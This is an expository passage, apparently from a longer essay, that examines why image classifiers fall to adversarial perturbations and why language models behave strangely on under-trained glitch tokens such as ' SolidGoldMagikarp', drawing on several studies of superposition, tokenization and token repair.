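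The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The last column is for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that avoids solutions where a slight change in the weights would raise the loss steeply.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level out of 255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 levels | 39.6% | 16.2% |
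| 5 levels | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 levels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The smallest attacks mainly exploit bugs, while larger attacks almost always change features that the other networks also use. The panda's perturbation was also about one level, but these results may not apply to it, because a CIFAR-10 picture has only about a fiftieth as many pixel values as the panda picture, so small changes have fewer values over which to add up.

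Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs but did not make the features any harder to change. The average perturbation needed to alter them had a size of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that the bugs and the fragility of the features are separate weaknesses.

Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes to adversarial examples, the same alterations used in training the network. Standard examples kept their false label 95.1 percent of the time. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method so that they did not transfer, 85.7 percent went back to the true label. A bug seems to depend on a precise match between the perturbation and one network's weights, which a slight rotation can disrupt.

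The score could misclassify an artifact of the networks as a feature of the data, because it counts any pattern that four networks with the same design and training respond to, and all four could share the artifact. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum, so the cutoff of 0.10 is only a convenience.

Another finding by Crawford and colleagues suggests that the data do not fully determine a network's features. Li and colleagues had found that networks trained on "robustified" pictures had little robustness against stronger attacks, and argued that the data could not be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues also found that, under an attack of 8 levels, a network trained on these pictures was only 2.0 percent accurate, while an adversarially trained network was 61.6 percent accurate. But fewer than 10 percent of the successful attacks on the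 first network scored as bugs. It had apparently learned non-robust features again, even though the pictures were meant to contain only robust ones. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes its input, not on the task alone.

### Features that share space

A network may also be vulnerable because of how it stores its features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and a layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a common classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of that size, so some of the class directions must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any given picture. When the network reads the strength of feature j, it gets

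aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is the true strength of feature i and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between the two directions.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 0.1. Without overlap, the target feature moves by 0.1. If 50 other features each overlap the target by 0.1, shifting each of them adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the target moves by 0.1 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.6. In an ordinary picture, few of the 50 would be present and their effects would partly cancel out, but the attacker moves all of them at once, each in the direction that adds to the target's shift.

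*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this explanation with small networks that compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition developed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited examples. The weakness in Nakkiran's black and white squares, by contrast, came from memorizing wrong labels. The researchers hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

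Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that adversarial examples come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. They trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

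Nobody can directly count the features in a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and assumed that more superposition would make this harder. The autoencoders did better on more robust versions of ResNet-18. Pictures altered by repeated small attack steps activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last group of layers as clean pictures did, as one would expect if attacks work by changing many features at once.

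Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether robustness changed too, so their result for real networks is compatible with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training may make a network robust by removing brittle features, which would free up space only as a side effect.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the perturbations that attacks would find. In their artificial task, each input lists evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The networks had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the representations of different classes overlapped. The team calculated perturbations from these overlaps, and standard attacks matched them with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where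 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The experiment also suggests another explanation of transfer, that correlations in the data lead networks to arrange their features similarly. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks arranged their features in different ways, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. With strong correlations, the arrangements were nearly the same, and 98 percent transferred. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence for a shared predictive pattern than it first appears, because networks trained on the same data can develop the same overlap between features even if that overlap does not itself predict the label.

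The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between classes in that layer. When the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but with ten dimensions it was 0.16. Overlap between the classes therefore explains little about these attacks when the layer has enough room for all of them, although features in earlier layers may overlap too. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

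### Strange responses from ordinary features

If superposition causes an adversarial example, the network's strange response may come from ordinary features. A perturbation toward "gibbon" might slightly shift a network's features for gravel, wire fencing, knitted wool and dozens of other familiar things. The combined changes would look like static because nothing in the scene connects them. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust or brittle depending on how a network stores it. "Non-robust" would then describe how the feature is stored rather than the feature itself.

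On this account, the premise that the response reflects something learned is only partly true. The network learned about gravel and gibbons, and it learned to store them in overlapping directions because that lowered its loss. But the overlap contains no information about gibbons, so a person who sees no gibbon in the perturbation has not overlooked evidence of one.

The result from relabelled pictures is the hardest for this account to explain. A new network starts with random weights, so it shares no overlaps with the old one, yet it learns to recognize real frogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but none of their experiments tests this. The new network may learn from the part of the perturbation that changes the target feature directly, which is 0.1 of the total shift of 0.6 in the worked example. That part would be real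 evidence of a frog, too faint for a person to notice, and the other 0.5 would come from the way the first network stores its features.

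## Anomalous tokens in language models

Anyone can trigger an anomalous token by pasting in an ordinary-looking string, whereas an adversarial image requires an attacker. The problem begins in the token's embedding.

### A search for something else

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes work on a tool to find prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. The tool relied on related tokens having nearby embeddings. To check this, Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the center of each cluster, expecting it to fit the cluster's theme. The same few strings kept turning up whatever the theme was, among them " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them were among the tokens closest to the center of all 50,257 embeddings.

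Geometry explains why the anomalous tokens appeared close to the averages of so many groups of tokens. Embeddings in these models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. If ten unrelated tokens each lie at distance 1 from the overall center, their average lies about 0.32 from the center but 0.95 from each of the ten. A token at the center is therefore closer to the average than any member of the group is. Related tokens lie closer to their own average, but the effect can persist. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) credit a commenter with identifying this as hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be close neighbors of very many others.

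A token's closeness to the center does not explain why it is anomalous. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.06 from the center, while the average token lies 1.00 away. But in GPT-2 XL, the anomalous tokens are among the farthest from the center.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat every token in the vocabulary. They used a program to discard the tokens it repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT to copy in lists of 50, and it failed on 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". Most were pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". They classed the other 133 or so as "truly weird", although they admit the boundary is fuzzy.

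When asked to repeat the anomalous token " DevOnline", GPT-3 replied "dog". When asked to repeat "EStreamFrame", it replied with a different anomalous token, "SpaceEngineers". It responded to other requests by complaining that it could not hear, or by saying that the user had no permission to view a page. It responded to " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half.

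The same prompt should have produced the same reply every time, because Rumbelow and Watkins had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. At that setting the model always picks the token with the highest score. They suspect rounding errors, which can differ slightly from run to run. These errors can change which token is picked when two have almost the same score, but they rarely matter otherwise. If they are right, the banana reply was one of several that scored about equally well.

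The published replies are a selection from many thousands that Rumbelow and Watkins collected by trying twelve wordings for each of 133 tokens, often repeatedly. They estimated that about 15 percent of the replies contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that GPT-3 can repeat without difficulty. Such replies are much harder to read as signs of a hidden personality than insults are.

In the most useful control, GPT-J received three examples of correct copying and then a new string to copy. It copied 100 of 100 English words and 100 of 100 random alphanumeric strings, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. A tokenizer cuts a random string into familiar pieces, which the model can copy one by one. The model usually fails when a single unfamiliar token stands for the whole string.

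### How training leaves tokens behind

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It then repeatedly finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary is full. A string common in the sample can become a single token even if it is rare elsewhere. The anomalous tokens " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" are the usernames of prolific members of a Reddit forum where people count upward, one number per comment. Other anomalous tokens look like labels from online shops or the log files of games.

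Developers then train the model, often on a different and more carefully filtered collection of text. If they filter out the counting threads, the usernames remain in the vocabulary but nearly vanish from the training text. OpenAI has not published the data that would confirm this for GPT-3. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, did publish their tokenizer's data, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several of its under-trained tokens to single documents. One of these documents repeats a long run of placeholder Latin without spaces.

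In simplified form, each training step changes the input embedding e of a token t as follows:

eₜ ← (1 − ηλ) eₜ − η ∂L/∂eₜ

Here L is the loss, η is the step size, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a common rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If the token is absent from the text, its embedding has no effect on the loss, so the last term is zero. The embedding then stays at its random starting value or, with weight decay, shrinks toward zero. Training also does not adjust the rest of the network to use it.

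Output works differently, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary each time it predicts the next one. A token's score is the product of its output embedding u and a list of numbers h that summarizes the text so far. Training changes u by the rule

uₜ ← uₜ − η (pₜ − cₜ) h

where pₜ is the probability the model gave the token, and cₜ is 1 if the token was correct and 0 if not. A token that is never correct moves away from h at every step. All such tokens get similar pushes, so their output embeddings come to point in a similar direction, and the model learns never to produce them. This would explain why ChatGPT often stalled after an opening quotation mark when asked to repeat an anomalous token.

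GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output. Training updates to the output embeddings therefore also move the input embeddings, which may be why the anomalous tokens ended up close together. GPT-J keeps the two sets separate, so its cluster needs another explanation. More than 20 of the tokens nearest its center lie at almost the same distance from it, between 0.062 and 0.064, as one would expect if training had left them all near a single point. GPT-3 gave the strangest replies, but Rumbelow and Watkins could not check its embeddings because OpenAI had not released them.

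### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo used this account to find under-trained tokens, those that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. If a model has separate input embeddings, they look for unusually short ones. If input and output share embeddings, they look for those that point in nearly the same direction as the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as entries that developers reserve for later. They then test the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary with prompts designed to make the model repeat each token. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1 percent or more.

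The developers of the open model OLMo supplied counts of how often each token appeared in the first pass through its training data. The embedding measures followed these counts closely, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 tokens that ranked as most suspicious on the embedding measures.

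"Fishing for Magikarp" (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports under-trained tokens in every model examined, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

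GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same tokens, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to create them. The models also differ in other ways, but a mismatch between vocabulary and training data would produce the gap in their anomalous tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed failure in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so the string is not anomalous in every model that has a token for it.

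### Tokens that models partly know

Some anomalous tokens did occur in training, but only in narrow contexts. Byte-pair encoding creates many of them as intermediate steps toward longer tokens. The tokenizer had to add " TheNitrome" to its vocabulary before it could build " TheNitromeFan". After that, it nearly always merged " TheNitrome" with "Fan", so the shorter token seldom appeared by itself. Similarly, "ysics" presumably appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, but as the end of "physics", so "physics" was a sensible guess at what the user wanted.

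ChatGPT's reply of "182" to " TheNitromeFan" may have a related cause. Comments on the counting forum are mostly numbers, so a model that saw a few of them could have learned that this username appears with numbers and little else. At one point, ChatGPT also repeated " Smartstocks", another username from the forum, as "406". Rumbelow and Watkins report that a colleague thought GPT's training data included the website of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, although " petertodd" was among the tokens that drew the darkest replies.

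In a more recent example, from 2025, GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and replied with a Malayalam word that means "people". The clue to this token came from gpt-oss, an open-weights model that OpenAI released that year and that shares GPT-5's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. About 936 of gpt-oss's embeddings are very short. They belong mainly to reserved tokens and to bytes that ordinary text does not use, which suggests that training never touched them. But many stranger tokens, including Chinese phrases from spam and adult websites, have unusually long embeddings. GPT-5 identified one of these phrases as Chinese and related to watching something, but it failed to recognize others.

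A random embedding would be unlikely to produce a reply so close in meaning to the Abkhaz word. The under-trained token may have appeared in GPT-5's training data often enough for the model to learn roughly what it means, but too rarely for the model to distinguish it from words for similar things in other languages. One example cannot establish this, but GPT-5's partly correct interpretation of the Chinese phrase is consistent with it.

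### Respelling the token

If the fault lies in one token's embedding, the model should handle the same text better when it is encoded as other tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GlitchPatch* on ten open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Their method replaces a glitch token with several normal tokens that spell out the same text, without changing the model or tokenizer.

In one example, a model took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts. Given "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described an icon library. GlitchPatch gets the right answer without adding the space, by changing only how the string is split into tokens.

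For each token, the team searched for up to eight promising ways to divide the text, kept the one that worked best on trial prompts, and checked it on separate prompts. The chosen divisions fixed 85.1 percent of glitch tokens on average. This is strong evidence that the unchanged models already had most of the abilities they seemed to lack, since they could copy and spell these strings once the text came in a form they had learned to use.

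Bad embeddings are only part of the problem. If they were all of it, almost any split into normal tokens should have worked, but splitting each glitch token into the two pieces from which the tokenizer had built it fixed only 38 to 44 percent in the three models where the team tried this. The models also depend on which pieces they get, and the search succeeds partly because it tries several splits.

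Tang and colleagues define glitch tokens broadly, as any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of. Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 of them in its vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. It fails to repeat 16,884 tokens, or 6.8 percent of the vocabulary. That share is still far above the usual range in Land and Bartolo's results, but Tang and colleagues count a single inexact copy as a failure, whereas Land and Bartolo required the model to give the token almost no probability. Many of the 16,884 are probably more like "ysics" than " SolidGoldMagikarp". When only failures to repeat are counted, GlitchPatch still fixes an average of 82.2 percent of them across the ten models.

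Open models from 2026 still have tokens that they cannot reliably repeat. The evidence about the leading closed models is weaker. Land and Bartolo found tokens that disrupted Claude 2.1, but none of the same candidates worked on Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer. Tang and colleagues state that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing online posts for both. The GPT-6 post is a bug report about endless repetition. An under-trained token can cause this, but so can other faults.

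*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong user Hruss, describes how Claude Opus 5 responded to the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. The model often wrote a message that a user might have sent, as if its task were to finish the prompt. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes a similar reaction to punctuation alone. Under-training cannot explain this, because dashes and everyday English words are among the most common things in any training set. A better explanation is that the model failed to detect where the user's message ended.

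### Bananas and the alien reading

A person who sees an unfamiliar written character might say that they can't read it, but would not normally answer "You are a banana". People who gain sight or hearing late in life also don't react to their first sights and sounds with insults. This comparison gives the alien reading some support, because human minds seem to handle completely new input in a more orderly way.

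The comparison is not quite fair, because a reader can break an unfamiliar character down into lines and dots, and a newly sighted person goes on learning from what they see. GPT-3 could do neither, and its task was to produce text. A closer human parallel is an electrode that stimulates a patient's visual cortex, causing flashes of light that correspond to nothing in the room. The flashes reveal something about the cortex, but not how the patient really sees the world.

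A simpler explanation of the banana reply is that an arbitrary input gave an arbitrary output. The later layers process whatever embedding they get, and in GPT-3's case the results were mostly ordinary English, such as apologies, insults and notices about restricted pages. A fixed embedding can lead to the same answer every time even if its value is an accident, so ChatGPT's regular reply of "distribute" to " SolidGoldMagikarp" need not mean anything.

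This explanation came after the discovery, so it looks more obvious now than it was. Few people would have guessed in 2022 that asking a chatbot to copy a username could get them insulted. It is reasonable to expect more surprises when models receive inputs unlike their training data. But such surprises only show how well people can predict a model, and even a simple device, such as a thermostat with a loose wire, can behave unexpectedly.

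The alien argument depends on the odd response reflecting something the model learned. For a token that never appeared in training, the evidence is against this on the input side, because the model had no examples of the token to learn from. The model does learn not to produce the token, but this is unremarkable and accurate, since the token is never the right answer. Partly known tokens fit the premise better, but the models seem to have learned that a username goes with numbers, or that an Abkhaz word has to do with people. A human reader with the same limited evidence could have learned the same associations.

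The argument also requires that whatever causes the odd response shape ordinary behavior. The embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" doesn't meet this requirement, because it affects a reply only when the token is in the text. Tokenization does, since every prompt goes through the tokenizer. Before developing GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues tried deleting the tokenizer rules that build glitch tokens, which also changed how the tokenizer divided many normal strings. In Qwen3.8, "Infrastructure" went from one token to three, and the model failed a test that it had passed before. The same happened to 6.5 percent of Qwen3.8's normal tokens and 9.7 percent of those in Llama 3.1 8B, although the text would have looked the same to a human reader. So even with familiar words, the models depend on something people never notice. But this dependence is on the form in which text reaches a model, and it doesn't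 show how the model thinks about infrastructure once it has recognized the word.
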